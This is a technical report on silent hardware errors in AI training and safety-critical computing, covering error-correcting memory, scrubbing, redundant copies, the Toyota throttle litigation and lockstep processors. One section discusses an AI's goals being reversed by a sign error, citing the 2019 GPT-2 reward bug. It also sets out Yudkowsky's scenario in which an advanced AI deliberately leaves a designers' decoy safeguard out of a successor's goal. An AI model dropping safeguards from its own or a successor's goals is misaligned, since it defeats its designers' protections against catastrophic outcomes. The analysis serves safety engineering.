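Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found an exception in the forward pass. Errors in queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but did the most damage by the end of training, while errors in most other parts caused a visible jump in the loss that faded. They corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the training steps, far more corruption than one particle strike would cause. The result suggests that monitoring the loss can miss the most harmful errors, so they propose calculating queries and keys twice and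 comparing the results. Combined with two safeguards that need less computation, this slowed training by 2% to 7%.

### How developers find bad machines

The cloud provider that supplied the faulty machines tests each machine when it is new and again whenever a customer returns it. The tests include a short training run with a known correct result. They can't catch a defect that develops during a training run lasting months, and Ma and colleagues confirm that some of their 15 machines were healthy at first.

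Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), estimated that silent corruption would affect training every week or two. Google's engineers made the calculations exactly repeatable so they could rerun a step and look for differences. They also tested idle and spare machines.

By the time of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the training software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums (short numerical summaries of the data) from each chip to find the faulty one. Previously, this search could take many hours. The software repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of these repeats revealed real hardware corruption, which is about one in every 6,700 training steps. The other 94% were false alarms, but repeating one step in 400 adds little computation.

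The true number of corrupted steps is probably higher, because a step with normal measurements doesn't trigger a repeat. One machine that Ma and colleagues tested made errors constantly without any visible change in the loss.

### Could one flipped bit reverse an AI's goals?

A single bit flip could in principle reverse an AI's goal if the AI stores that goal as an explicit score. Suppose a program rates three plans at 8, 0 and −100 and carries out the one with the highest score. If a bit flip reverses the sign of every score, the ratings become −8, 0 and 100, and the program chooses the worst plan.

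A software bug caused a reversal of this kind at OpenAI in 2019, when researchers were training the language model GPT-2 with a reward based on human ratings of its text. A single wrong minus sign made the model produce only sexually explicit text, according to *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of a video about the incident. The raters had been told to give such text very low scores, so with the sign reversed it earned the highest reward. Another part of the training kept the text close to normal English, so the output was fluent instead of gibberish. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after the training had finished.

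A bit flip could have the same effect if it hit the sign bit of a number that multiplies the reward. That is one bit in 800 billion in a computer with 100 gigabytes of memory, and error-correcting memory would normally repair the flip. The 2019 bug was in the program itself, so restarting the computer would not have removed it.

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, considers a much more powerful system and outcomes worse than human extinction. If an AI contains an exact description V of everything people value, a single wrong sign is enough to make it pursue −V, the worst outcome by human standards. Yudkowsky argues that designers should keep an AI far from any design that pursues −V, so that no single error can produce one.

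Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy to the AI's goal. The designers would define some harmless event, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a particular code on it, as the worst possible outcome. If a cosmic ray then flipped the sign of the goal, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper instead of maximising suffering. Yudkowsky rejects this simple version because the AI would realise that the event is only likely to happen because its own goal mentions it, and would leave the decoy out of the goal of any successor it built.

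His preferred solution is to give early advanced AIs limited tasks and no full description of human values. The AI would avoid any large effect on the world that its operators had not approved. Reversing its goal could still be disastrous, but the AI would not contain the information needed to identify a fate worse than death. However, developers could not use such an AI to learn human values in general.

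Yudkowsky distinguishes outcomes worse than extinction from ordinary catastrophes. For ordinary catastrophes, he raises and accepts the objection that engineers don't redesign a calculator because a wrong sign would turn 34 into −34; they just prevent the error. His reason is that any AI powerful enough to save the world is also close to one that could destroy it. He argues that outcomes worse than extinction are a much smaller set of outcomes to avoid, so designers can stay well away from them, and that they are so bad that even a tiny probability matters.

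The argument depends on the AI having an explicit goal that a small change can reverse. Current language models are not built this way. The reward is part of the training software, and what the model learned from it is spread over billions of weights. Flipping the sign bit of one weight might change it from 0.02 to −0.02, which slightly alters many calculations but doesn't turn every preference into its opposite.

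The experiments are consistent with this. Altenbernd and colleagues saw no measurable effect from flipping sign bits during training. In finished models, random flips caused crashes, garbled text and wrong answers. Huang and colleagues observed the closest thing to an organised change in behaviour, a model that sometimes switched from English to Chinese. This shows that a fault can push a model from one learned pattern into another, which is far from reversing its goals. However, the studies mostly measured accuracy, so they might have missed a subtle change in a model's goals.

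Sign errors are a more realistic concern for robots and cars whose planning software gives each route a numerical score that includes a penalty for collisions. If a flip turns that penalty into a reward, the planner may select a route that hits something until the software reloads the number. Since the penalty occupies only a few bytes, storing a second copy and comparing the two would require almost no extra memory or computation.

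## Error-correcting memory and protected copies

If a computer stores a number twice, a difference between the copies reveals an error but not which copy is right. A third copy makes it possible to tell, but triples the memory needed. An error-correcting code (ECC) can also find and repair a wrong bit, and in a typical server it needs only an eighth more memory.

### How a code finds the wrong bit

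The simplest check is a parity bit, an extra bit set so that the total number of 1s is even. One flip makes the total odd, which shows that a bit is wrong but not which one. A Hamming code uses several parity bits, each covering a different group of positions, so the combination of failed checks gives the position of the flipped bit.

The (7,4) version stores four data bits in seven positions. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, and positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold data.

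| Check bit | Positions in its group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Each position belongs to the groups whose numbers add up to it. Position 6, for example, is in groups 2 and 4.

Suppose the data is 1011, so positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold 1, 0, 1 and 1. The data bits in group 1 include two 1s, so check bit 1 is 0. Those in group 2 include three, so check bit 2 is 1. Those in group 4 include two, so check bit 4 is 0. The memory stores 0110011.

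A particle then flips position 6, and the stored word becomes 0110001. When the processor reads it, the hardware counts the 1s in each group again:

1. Group 1 has two, an even number, so it passes.
2. Group 2 has three, so it fails.
3. Group 4 has one, so it fails.

Groups 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 = 6, so the hardware flips position 6 back and recovers 1011. If every group passes, the hardware treats the word as correct.

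This code cannot correct two flips. If positions 3 and 5 both flip, group 1 still passes because it contains both, while groups 2 and 4 fail. A single flip in position 6 would produce the same pattern, so the hardware flips bit 6, which was correct. The data now reads 0101 instead of 1011, and all the checks pass.

### The code common in servers

Server memory usually adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits. With seven check bits, the checks can fail in 127 different combinations, enough to identify a single wrong bit in any of 71 positions (64 data bits and 7 check bits). Six would give only 63 combinations, too few for 70 positions.

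The eighth check bit is a parity bit for the whole word, and it allows the hardware to detect double errors. A single flip makes the overall parity odd. Two flips leave it even but cause some of the other checks to fail, which indicates that two bits are wrong. The checks don't identify which two, so the hardware reports the error without repairing it. Engineers call this SECDED, for "single error correction, double error detection".

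Three flipped bits make the overall parity odd, as one does. With such a code, the hardware treats more than half of all triple errors as single errors, so it changes a fourth bit and passes on the wrong value as if it were correct.

### Surviving a failed chip

A memory module often has eight chips for data and a ninth for the check bits, and each chip supplies eight bits of every word. If one chip fails, up to eight bits of each word are wrong, which is more than SECDED can correct. Stronger codes, often sold under the name Chipkill, treat the bits from each chip as a single symbol and can repair a symbol however many of its bits are wrong.

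Ordinary arithmetic can illustrate the principle. Suppose four chips hold the numbers 3, 7, 2 and 5. The memory also stores two check values: the plain sum, 17, and a sum in which each number is multiplied by its chip's position, 3 + 14 + 6 + 20 = 43. If the third chip fails and returns 9 instead of 2, the sums become 24 and 64, which are too high by 7 and 21. The first difference is the size of the error. Dividing the second by the first gives 3, the position of the bad chip. Subtracting 7 from 9 restores the correct value.

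Reed-Solomon codes work similarly, using arithmetic in which every result fits into a fixed number of bits. They need either more check data than SECDED for the same number of data bits or longer words spread over more chips.

Even these codes are designed for errors that stay within one symbol, but the failing driver circuits in HBM3 stacks can cause errors that spread beyond one.

### What current processors protect

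Protection varies by chip and by type of memory. Nvidia's A100 and H100 have error-correcting codes on their main memory, caches and register files. They can also replace an unreliable row of main memory cells with a spare row. The codes don't cover the arithmetic circuits or most of the control logic.

In cars, the small microcontrollers that run steering and brakes usually have error-correcting codes on both their working memory and their program memory. The larger computers that run neural networks often use low-power memory, which has no extra chip for check bits. Some of them store the check bits in part of the ordinary memory instead, a method called inline ECC. This reduces capacity and speed, and designers can leave it off.

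"ECC" on a product sheet may refer only to the small error-correcting code built into every DDR5 memory chip, which repairs one wrong bit in a block of 128. Manufacturers added this code largely to compensate for weak cells. It doesn't cover the wires between the memory and the processor, so a server still needs separate check bits for those.

In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), an engineer who has worked on safety-critical software for nearly 45 years, writes that airliner computers typically have error-correcting memory. They don't use the radiation-hardened chips found on many satellites, because those are bigger, heavier and slower and use more power. Some aircraft units lack error-correcting memory, including one on an Airbus A330 that pitched down in flight.

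### Scrubbing

SECDED can repair one flipped bit per word, so a second flip in the same word is dangerous if the first is still there. When a processor reads a damaged word, it receives the corrected value, but some memory controllers leave the wrong bit in memory. Errors may also remain in words that go unread for hours, such as those that hold an emergency-stop routine.

Scrubbing solves this. At regular intervals, the hardware reads every word in turn, corrects any single error and writes the repaired word back.

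If upsets hit a word at a rate of r per hour and the hardware scrubs it every T hours, the average number of upsets between two scrubs is rT. When this number is small, the chance of two upsets in the same interval is about (rT)²/2. There are 1/T intervals per hour, so

double errors per word per hour ≈ r²T/2.

At 40,000 feet on a polar route, for example, Dyer's SRAM has about 2.5 upsets per gigabyte per hour. For a 72-bit word, this gives an upset rate of r = 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. With hourly scrubbing, the rate of double errors per word is r²T/2, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per hour. A gigabyte contains 125 million words, so the total is 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ double errors per hour, or 32 FIT.

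| Time between scrubs | Double errors in one gigabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 320 FIT |
| 1 hour | 32 FIT |
| 1 minute | 0.5 FIT |

Without an error-correcting code, the same memory would gain more than two wrong bits every hour. Scrubbing every minute also uses only a tiny fraction of modern memory's bandwidth, because it reads less than 20 megabytes per second.

The double-error rate rises with the square of the upset rate r, so a solar storm increases double errors much more than single ones. In Dyer's model of the 1956 storm, upsets at this altitude are about 1,000 times as frequent as normal, which makes double errors a million times as frequent. The gigabyte would then have a double error about every 30 hours with hourly scrubbing, or every 1,900 hours with scrubbing every minute. An aircraft that might meet such a storm therefore needs much more frequent scrubbing than the normal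 upset rate would require.

Scrubbing can't repair a permanently bad memory cell, which undermines the calculation. The bad cell uses up the code's single correction, so the next upset anywhere else in that word causes a double error. At the rate above, that one word contributes about 22 FIT, almost as much as the other 125 million words combined under hourly scrubbing. Replacing weak rows is therefore important, and repeated corrections at one address are a useful warning.

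### What gets past the code

The formula also holds only if upsets are independent, but one particle can flip several neighbouring bits. In the Saab flight experiment, about 2% of upsets affected several bits. If all of those flipped two bits in the same word, the gigabyte in the example would have an uncorrectable error every 18 hours, however often it was scrubbed.

Designers prevent most of these errors by interleaving, or placing the bits of each word far apart on the chip so that neighbouring cells belong to different words. A particle that flips three adjacent cells then causes one error in each of three words, and the code corrects all three. But even if only one in a thousand multi-bit upsets still hit two bits of one word, the rate would be about 56,000 FIT, far above the 32 FIT from independent flips. A calculation based only on r²T/2 can therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

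The code also protects a value only while it is in memory. Daniels notes that ECC in an airliner's main memory doesn't protect the processor's cache and registers. Many newer chips have codes for those too, but the arithmetic circuits remain exposed. In Rech's beam tests, logic circuits caused most of the silent corruptions that got past the code.

ECC memory generates valid check bits for whatever value it receives, so it can't detect that a value was already wrong when it arrived. If the defective core at Meta that calculated 0 instead of 156 had written its result to fault-free ECC memory, every later read would have returned 0 with no error reported. ECC memory also can't detect a software bug that writes to the wrong address. Catching a wrong calculation requires another calculation to compare it with, for example on a second processor.

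When the hardware detects an error it can't repair, the usual response is to stop the program or restart the computer. This delays work in a data centre, as it did in Meta's Llama 3 training run, but in a car the stop or restart could come at a critical moment.

Suppose a fleet drives 500 million hours a year and each car's computer has one uncorrectable error per 89,000 hours, the rate for the H100s on the Delta system. If each error causes a 20-second restart, the fleet would have about 5,600 restarts a year. With one 3.6-second critical period per hour, as in the earlier estimate, about 0.7% of those restarts, or 37 a year, would overlap with a critical period. The real number would probably be lower because the H100 has more memory than most car computers. Still, even a detected error can cause an accident if the car has nothing to take over during the restart.

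A better response depends on what the damaged word contained. Some processors can mark the word as bad and let the software handle the error. If the word was part of a camera image, the program can skip that image. If it was a weight, the program can reload it from permanent storage. A restart is necessary only if the word was part of data that can't be replaced, such as the operating system's own records.

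### Three copies in software

Software can protect data in memory that has no error-correcting code, or add a second layer of protection to memory that does. Daniels describes an example from the early 2000s, when he helped write the software that extends and retracts the landing gear of the Airbus A380. The system relied mainly on redundant hardware for protection, but the European regulator also required the software to protect against upsets.

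The developers first analysed which data could cause a hazard if it were wrong. They then kept three copies of each critical value, one of them with every bit inverted. Suppose the value 00000001 means "extend the gear". The memory holds:

- 00000001
- 00000001
- 11111110

If an upset changes the first copy to 00000000, the software inverts the third copy, finds that the result matches the second, and restores the first.

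Storing one of the three copies with its bits inverted helps detect faults that write the same value everywhere. If a fault sets a whole block of memory to zero, three ordinary copies would all read 00000000 and agree. An inverted copy would become 11111111 when its bits are flipped back for reading, and the mismatch would expose the fault.

The A380 software also kept a count of corrupted copies in non-volatile memory. Daniels suspects that upsets are common at cruising altitude and would like to know the count. It would be rare direct evidence of how often such protection is needed.

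Triple copies also have limits. If the program calculates a wrong value and stores it three times, all three copies agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. An upset can also change the value in a register after the software has compared the copies. The method triples the memory for each value and adds work to every read, so developers use it only for selected data and may leave out something important.

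A checksum is more practical than three copies for a large neural network. OpenPilot's network occupies about 23 megabytes, so three copies would fit in memory, but comparing them for every camera image would triple the amount of data to read. The software could instead calculate a checksum of the weights every few seconds and reload them if the checksum has changed. A wrong weight could then affect the car for a few seconds instead of the rest of the drive.

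Daniels also summarises the aviation industry's guidance on writing software that tolerates upsets. The recommendations include rewriting the processor's configuration settings often, checking that memory addresses are within a valid range, repeating calculations, and avoiding tests of whether two numbers are exactly equal. For example, if a loop stops only when its counter equals 10, and a bit flip changes the counter from 9 (1001 in binary) to 13 (1101), the loop misses 10 and keeps going. If the loop instead stops at 10 or more, it ends at the next test.

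### The Toyota throttle dispute

The best-known argument about missing memory protection concerns the 2005 Toyota Camry. Schmedding and colleagues use the same case to support their claim that transient faults have contributed to crashes.

The Toyota Camry had an electronic throttle system from the 2002 model year. In this system, sensors on the accelerator pedal send signals to a computer, which controls a motor that opens the throttle. After many drivers reported sudden acceleration, the US road-safety regulator asked NASA in 2010 to look for an electronic cause. NASA's engineers examined the 2005 Camry in most detail, including more than 280,000 lines of software.

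NASA considered two ways in which the electronics could open the throttle wide without leaving an error code. One required two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors. The other required the main processor to open the throttle wrongly while otherwise working normally, so that a second, monitoring processor detected no fault. NASA found no place in the software where corrupting a single variable would have this effect.

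According to NASA's report, the car has two protections against such corruption: memory that corrects single errors and detects double ones, and multiple copies of the throttle variables. The report also cautions that failing to prove an electronic cause does not rule one out, because no realistic amount of testing could.

The government's announcement in February 2011 was much more definite. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas" (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2019).

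### The missing protection

The question came up again in October 2013, when an Oklahoma court heard a case about a 2005 Camry that had crashed in 2007. The driver, Jean Bookout, was injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. The plaintiffs blamed the throttle system, but Toyota's lawyer suggested that Bookout had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake.

Their main software witness was Michael Barr, an engineer whose team had studied Toyota's code for about 18 months. In his testimony slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr wrote that the memory of the car's main processor had no error correction, although NASA had been told it did. The software kept second copies of many variables but not of some critical ones, including the target throttle angle and the operating system's list of active tasks.

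Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, likewise writes in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014) that NASA apparently credited the car with error correction because Toyota had said it was there. Koopman and Barr both testified for the plaintiffs, and Toyota continued to deny that its system was flawed. But Barr wrote in his slides that Toyota's expert had not rebutted his findings on memory protection.

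The software consisted of 24 tasks that took turns on the processor, and the operating system kept one bit for each task to show whether it was active. The missing copies matter because a task stopped if its bit flipped from 1 to 0. One task, which Barr calls "Task X", calculated the throttle angle from the position of the pedal. It also ran the cruise control and all five of the fail-safe modes that NASA had described, so a flip that stopped the throttle calculation also stopped the fail-safes. A separate task kept driving the throttle motor to the last angle that Task X had calculated.

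Koopman's general principle is that a part of a system can't reliably check itself, because a fault inside it can disable the check as well as the function. The Camry had checks outside Task X. A watchdog timer was supposed to restart the processor if the software stopped working, but Barr found that 15 of the 24 tasks could stop without any reaction from the car in at least one test. The monitoring processor also compared its own brake signal with the one the main processor reported. This comparison could detect the loss of Task X, but only after the driver pressed or released the brake.

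### What happened when testers stopped the task

Testers working for the plaintiffs deliberately stopped Task X in real cars. The result depended on what the driver was doing:

| Situation when Task X stopped | Effect | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control was accelerating to 68 mph | The car passed 90 mph | Pressing the brake |
| The driver was pressing both pedals at about 45 mph | The throttle stayed open for more than 30 seconds | Taking the foot completely off the brake |
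| The driver was pressing the accelerator, then moved to the brake | The throttle closed after about 0.2 seconds | The monitoring processor's brake check |

These tests show that one wrong bit could take the throttle out of the driver's control in a production car. In a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, Ladkin (2013) calls the lack of error correction in such a critical system very surprising for 2005. The tests don't show that a bit flipped in Bookout's car, because the testers stopped the task themselves.

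### Did it cause the crash?

Critics of the testimony have pointed to a gap between the tests and the accident. Barr assumed that Bookout used the pedals correctly, which leaves three possibilities for the moment when Task X stopped:

- If her foot was on the accelerator, she would then have moved it to the brake, and the monitoring processor would have closed the throttle.
- If her foot was already on the brake, she had released the accelerator earlier. Task X ran every few milliseconds, so it would have set the throttle to idle before it stopped.
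- If her foot was on neither pedal, the throttle would also have been at idle, except within a window of a few milliseconds.

In all three cases, the brakes should have stopped the car. The cruise-control test doesn't provide the missing evidence, because Barr accepted that cruise control was off at the time. The two-pedal test doesn't either, because it involves the kind of driver error he had ruled out.

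The theory therefore requires a second failure. The brake check may not have worked, though it did in every test Barr discussed, and he called it less than fully reliable. Alternatively, the stored throttle angle may also have changed to a high value. Barr argued that memory corruption can spread "like ricocheting bullets", so a single event could both stop the task and open the throttle. He did not identify a specific bug that would do this.

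A particle strike is an especially weak explanation for two such changes, because it normally affects only neighbouring cells. Even the first change would be rare. Koopman estimates that one model year of Camrys, about 430,000 cars, is driven 157 million hours a year. At the sea-level upset rate of Dyer's SRAM, the one bit that controls Task X would flip somewhere in that fleet about once in 10,000 years. If 1,000 other bits could have the same effect, a flip with that effect would happen about once in 10 years.

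Koopman's own estimate is much higher, but it includes every kind of dangerous fault, and he notes that the car's fail-safes would catch some of them. He assumes one hardware fault per chip every 100,000 hours, 2% of them dangerous, and gets 31 dangerous faults a year in the same fleet. NASA found that drivers reported unintended acceleration from any cause about once a year per 100,000 vehicles, or about four times a year for a fleet of this size. Many incidents probably go unreported, but the comparison suggests that most of the faults in Koopman's estimate would not make a car accelerate.

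Software bugs are a more plausible cause of widespread corruption. Barr reported that the software could use 94% of its stack, a working area of 4,096 bytes. Toyota had told NASA the figure was 41%. Some functions also called themselves repeatedly, which could use up the rest of the stack and overwrite other data. Error-correcting memory would not have prevented this, because the software would have stored the wrong values with valid check bits. Copies of the task list and the throttle angle might have exposed the damage.

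The physical evidence was ambiguous too. The car left about 150 feet of skid marks, which Koopman describes as a sign that the throttle was open while the driver braked. A lawyer for the plaintiffs told Safety Research & Strategies (2013) that the marks showed she was braking. But Ladkin notes in *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota* (2013), another message to the same list, that the court could not establish where the marks came from, and that Bookout attributed them to the parking brake.

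The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. A civil jury decides only what is more likely than not, and Barr said he could not identify the specific defect with complete certainty. Ladkin considers Barr's scenario a plausible cause but stresses that it could be consistent with the events without having caused them. He also points out that Toyota would have had to prove that a known weakness did not show itself on one particular day, which is almost impossible.

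The suspected error would have left no trace. Restarting the Camry resets its task list, and according to Ladkin, the car's event recorder depended on Task X, the task that had supposedly stopped. If the car had kept protected copies of its task list and counted mismatches in permanent memory, as the A380's landing-gear software did for its critical data, investigators could have checked whether the list had ever been corrupted.

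## Lockstep execution

In lockstep execution, two or more processor cores run the same instructions, and hardware compares their outputs. This can detect calculation errors that error-correcting memory misses. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes two-core lockstep as still the dominant protection for ASIL D functions, the most safety-critical ones in a car.

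### Two cores and a comparator

Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *SafeLS*, describe a typical design:

1. The hardware copies every input and sends it to both cores. The second core receives it two or three clock cycles after the first.
2. Both cores carry out the same instructions.
3. A buffer holds back the first core's outputs for the same number of cycles, so they reach the comparator together with the matching outputs of the second core.
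4. If the outputs agree, the comparator passes on one copy. To the rest of the chip, the pair behaves like a single core.
5. If they differ, the comparator raises an alarm.

Suppose both cores calculate a brake pressure of 40, or 00101000 in binary, and a particle strike turns the first core's result into 00001000, which is 8. The comparator detects the one differing bit and signals an error.

In a Texas Instruments microcontroller, the first core sends its output without waiting for the comparison. This keeps the processor fast, but a wrong output can leave the core two cycles before the alarm. At 200 million cycles per second, two cycles take 10 nanoseconds, which is far too short for a brake valve to move.

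The delay between the cores guards against common-cause failures. Without it, a dip in the supply voltage could corrupt the same addition in both cores, and the comparator would receive two identical wrong results. With a delay of two cycles, the dip might hit the first core at step 102 of the program and the second at step 100, so the errors would affect different results.

Designers also place the cores apart on the chip. In another Texas Instruments design, one core is mirrored and rotated by 90 degrees relative to the other, according to Electronic Design's *Lockstep Microcontroller For Industrial Applications*.

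Lockstep execution doesn't protect against software bugs or design bugs, which both cores share. In *Towards a Heterogeneous Fault Tolerance Architecture based on Arm and RISC-V Processors*, Rodrigues, Marques and colleagues propose pairing two different types of processor, which are less likely to share a bug.

### What the comparator misses

The comparator checks only the cores' outputs. In *The Arm Triple Core Lock-Step (TCLS) Processor*, Iturbe, Venu and colleagues measured how often errors reach the outputs of the Cortex-R5, a core that chipmakers often use in lockstep. They ran seven test programs in simulation, with more than a million injected faults for each. At most 5.6% of the transient faults reached the outputs, while up to 14.7% left a wrong value inside the core that had not reached the outputs when the program ended.

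Errors that reached the outputs took an average of 683 cycles to get there, or about 2 microseconds at 300 million cycles per second. Some took tens of thousands of cycles. This delay does no direct harm, because an error can't affect the steering until it leaves the core.

The two Cortex-R5 cores share their memory, caches and external connections, so these need separate protection. Error-correcting codes cover the memory. The comparator can also fail, so Texas Instruments builds two into its chip, and one keeps working while the other runs a self-test. Software on that chip has to turn on the comparison after startup, and if a programmer forgets this step, both cores run without being compared.

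Lockstep also passes on a wrong value if both cores receive the same wrong input. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and needs 16 metres to stop. Its neural network, running on a separate chip, places a stopped lorry 20 metres ahead. A fault in that chip changes the distance from 20 (00010100) to 84 (01010100) before the number reaches memory, so the check bits match the wrong value.

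A lockstep pair then reads the number to decide whether to brake. Both cores read 84, calculate that the car has 68 metres to spare and leave the brakes off. Their outputs are identical, but the car actually has 4 metres to spare, or about a quarter of a second.

A third core would also read 84. *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (Rogenmoser, Tortorella and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes in its lockstep design that the memories for data and instructions are reliable. Lockstep alone wouldn't have protected the Camry's task list either. If the bit for Task X had flipped in shared memory, both cores would have read the same list and skipped the task.

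### After a mismatch

If one core returns 40 and the other returns 8, the mismatch doesn't show which result is right, and a common-cause failure could have made both wrong. The rest of the system has to handle the mismatch.

The simplest response to a mismatch is to try again. Sarraseca and colleagues give the example of a braking program that runs every 50 milliseconds and has to reach a decision within 200 milliseconds. If one run ends in a mismatch, the system can discard the result and wait for the next run. This works for a transient fault, provided that two errors in a row are unlikely enough, but a permanent fault could spoil every run.

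A faster method is to return both cores to an earlier state. In the design by Rogenmoser and colleagues, the hardware copies each register value into a backup as the core writes it. An error-correcting code protects the backup, so it is still correct if a bit in the core's own register flips later. A mismatch blocks further copying and both cores reload the backup, so the hardware doesn't need to identify which core was wrong.

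| Recovery method | Time |
|---|---|
| Two or three cores reload a hardware backup (Rogenmoser and colleagues) | 0.06 microseconds |
| Three cores restore their registers through software (Rogenmoser and colleagues) | 0.8 microseconds |
| The same, for three Cortex-R5 cores (Iturbe and colleagues) | 8 microseconds |
| Two cores restart or return to a saved state (Iturbe and colleagues) | Typically milliseconds |
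| The system waits for the next run of the braking program (Sarraseca and colleagues) | 50 milliseconds |

These times are short compared with many fault-tolerant time intervals. In the earlier example of a narrow lane through roadworks, the car crossed the line 320 milliseconds after the fault, and steering back took 200. That leaves 120 milliseconds for detection and recovery, enough for any method in the table. But Iturbe and colleagues warn that recovery can make a critical task miss its deadline, even though a two-core comparator detects virtually every error. If the mismatch forces the whole driving computer to restart, the car could be without control for many seconds.

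When retrying fails, the system has to stop running the two cores as a pair. *Evolving safety systems* (Stroud, 2018), a blog post for the chip designer Arm, suggests taking the faulty core offline and continuing with the other at reduced performance. A separate check, such as a self-test, must first identify the faulty core, and the remaining core then runs without a second core to check it.

The car can also hand control to a driver or a second computer, or make a safe stop. A brake controller can safely switch itself off after a mismatch only if another part of the car can brake.

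Lockstep also interrupts work unnecessarily. Processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next, and a fault in the prediction circuit normally delays a core by only a few cycles. In lockstep, that delay puts the core out of step with the other and causes a mismatch, which interrupts the work. The second core also doubles the number of circuits in which a fault can occur. A lockstep pair therefore produces far fewer wrong outputs than a single core but stops more often.

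### Three cores, or cores that switch

With three cores, a majority vote can keep the system running. If the cores return 40, 8 and 40, the voter outputs 40. The core that returned 8 still needs repair, because a second error could leave no majority.

In the Arm design that Iturbe and colleagues describe, the repair works as follows:

1. The cores pause the program, and each writes out its 113 registers.
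2. The voter compares the three versions of every register and stores the majority value in error-correcting memory.
3. The hardware resets all three cores.
4. The cores load the stored values and continue from the same point in the program.

The chip in *Trikarenos* (2024) needs up to 700 cycles for a similar repair and can postpone it while critical code runs. If the same core keeps failing, the Arm design treats the damage as permanent, continues with the other two cores as a lockstep pair and signals that the chip needs replacing.

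When Iturbe and colleagues injected faults into one of the three cores, none caused a system error. But about 2% of the faults they injected into the voting and repair circuits disturbed the system, which then switched to its fail-safe state. PULP Platform, an academic chip-design project, reports that a three-core chip detected and corrected all core and memory faults when tested in neutron and proton beams, though the tests revealed other weak points.

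Protecting calculations with three cores often takes more than three times the chip area, according to *On-Demand Redundancy Grouping* (2022). Some designs make better use of that area by letting the cores work separately when safety matters less. Rogenmoser and colleagues built a cluster of 12 cores for spacecraft that can work independently, in pairs or in groups of three. On a matrix calculation, it performs 1,165 million operations per second with independent cores, 617 million in pairs and 414 million in threes. A satellite could use lockstep during an orbital manoeuvre and independent cores for processing images.

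Switching takes about a microsecond, so a car could in principle turn on lockstep only at critical moments. But when the cores enter lockstep, they all load the state of one main core. If that state already contains an error, every core starts with the same wrong value and the comparator can't detect the error. The software also has to identify the critical moment, which is difficult if the error is in its model of the road.

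### How much coverage is enough

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that a safety mechanism detects or controls. The remaining rate is

dangerous faults left = dangerous fault rate × (1 − diagnostic coverage).

If a chip has 1,000 FIT of dangerous faults and lockstep covers 99% of them, 10 FIT remain. The ASIL D target is fewer than 10 FIT for all the hardware the function needs, so 99% coverage falls just short.

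ISO 26262 sets two further targets, both of them ratios. The single-point fault metric measures how much of the hardware's total fault rate remains after subtracting the dangerous faults that get past the protection:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (uncontrolled dangerous FIT ÷ total FIT).

ASIL D requires at least 99%, ASIL C 97% and ASIL B 90%. "Total" means all the safety-related hardware, including the protective circuits.

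The latent fault metric covers faults that do no harm by themselves but remain hidden until a second fault occurs. If a comparator can no longer raise an alarm, the car drives normally, but the next wrong calculation will go unnoticed. The metric is

latent fault metric = 1 − (latent FIT ÷ (total FIT − uncontrolled dangerous FIT)),

and ASIL D requires at least 90%.

Suppose the cores in the example have 1,000 FIT and the comparator and alarm circuits another 200. The single-point metric is 1 − 10/1,200, or 99.2%, which passes. If nothing tests the comparator and alarm, all 200 FIT are latent, and the latent metric is 1 − 200/1,190, or 83%, which fails. A self-test at every startup that detects 90% of these faults leaves 20 FIT latent and raises the latent metric to 98%.

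A chip can have good ratios and still not be safe enough. With 100,000 FIT of dangerous faults and 99% coverage, a chip reaches 99% on the single-point metric but leaves 1,000 FIT uncovered, a hundred times the ASIL D limit. This matters for the large chips that run neural networks because they have more circuits where faults can occur.

### What driving processors document

Manufacturers document lockstep mainly for the processors that make control decisions. Texas Instruments (2022) includes pairs of Cortex-R5 cores in its TDA4 automotive chips. In lock mode, the second core only checks the first. The caches have error-correcting codes. The cores are set to run in lockstep or independently at startup, so unlike the spacecraft cluster, they can't switch modes during operation.

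Arm offers a similar choice in a much faster processor, the Cortex-A78AE. According to Arm's product brief, it supports ASIL D in lock mode and helps systems reach ASIL B in hybrid mode. In hybrid mode, the cores work independently and only the logic that connects them runs in lockstep. Arm recommends adding software self-tests in this mode. The journalist Nick Flaherty links the processor to driverless cars built around Nvidia's Orin computer.

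These documents describe what the chips can do, but not which mode a carmaker has chosen or whether the neural network has the same protection. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) reports that high-performance chips generally lack full redundancy for accelerators such as GPUs. A car can therefore have ASIL D cores controlling its brakes and still rely on an unchecked accelerator to detect pedestrians, as in the lorry example.

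### Why AI accelerators rarely run in lockstep

The most obvious obstacle is the need for twice the hardware. Two accelerators in lockstep do the work of one, so a carmaker that needs one 100-watt accelerator in each car would have to buy, power and cool two. Duplication is practical in a small brake controller because its cores take up little space and use little power.

Comparing two large chips at every clock cycle is also difficult. *PEEK* (Wang, Guo et al., 2026) points out that even for large general-purpose cores, the comparison needs long wires that reduce the clock speed. Stroud adds that complex processors are less predictable. A GPU usually gives the next task to whichever of its units is free. If one memory access takes slightly longer on the second GPU, the two chips do their work in a different order, and their outputs no longer match cycle by cycle.

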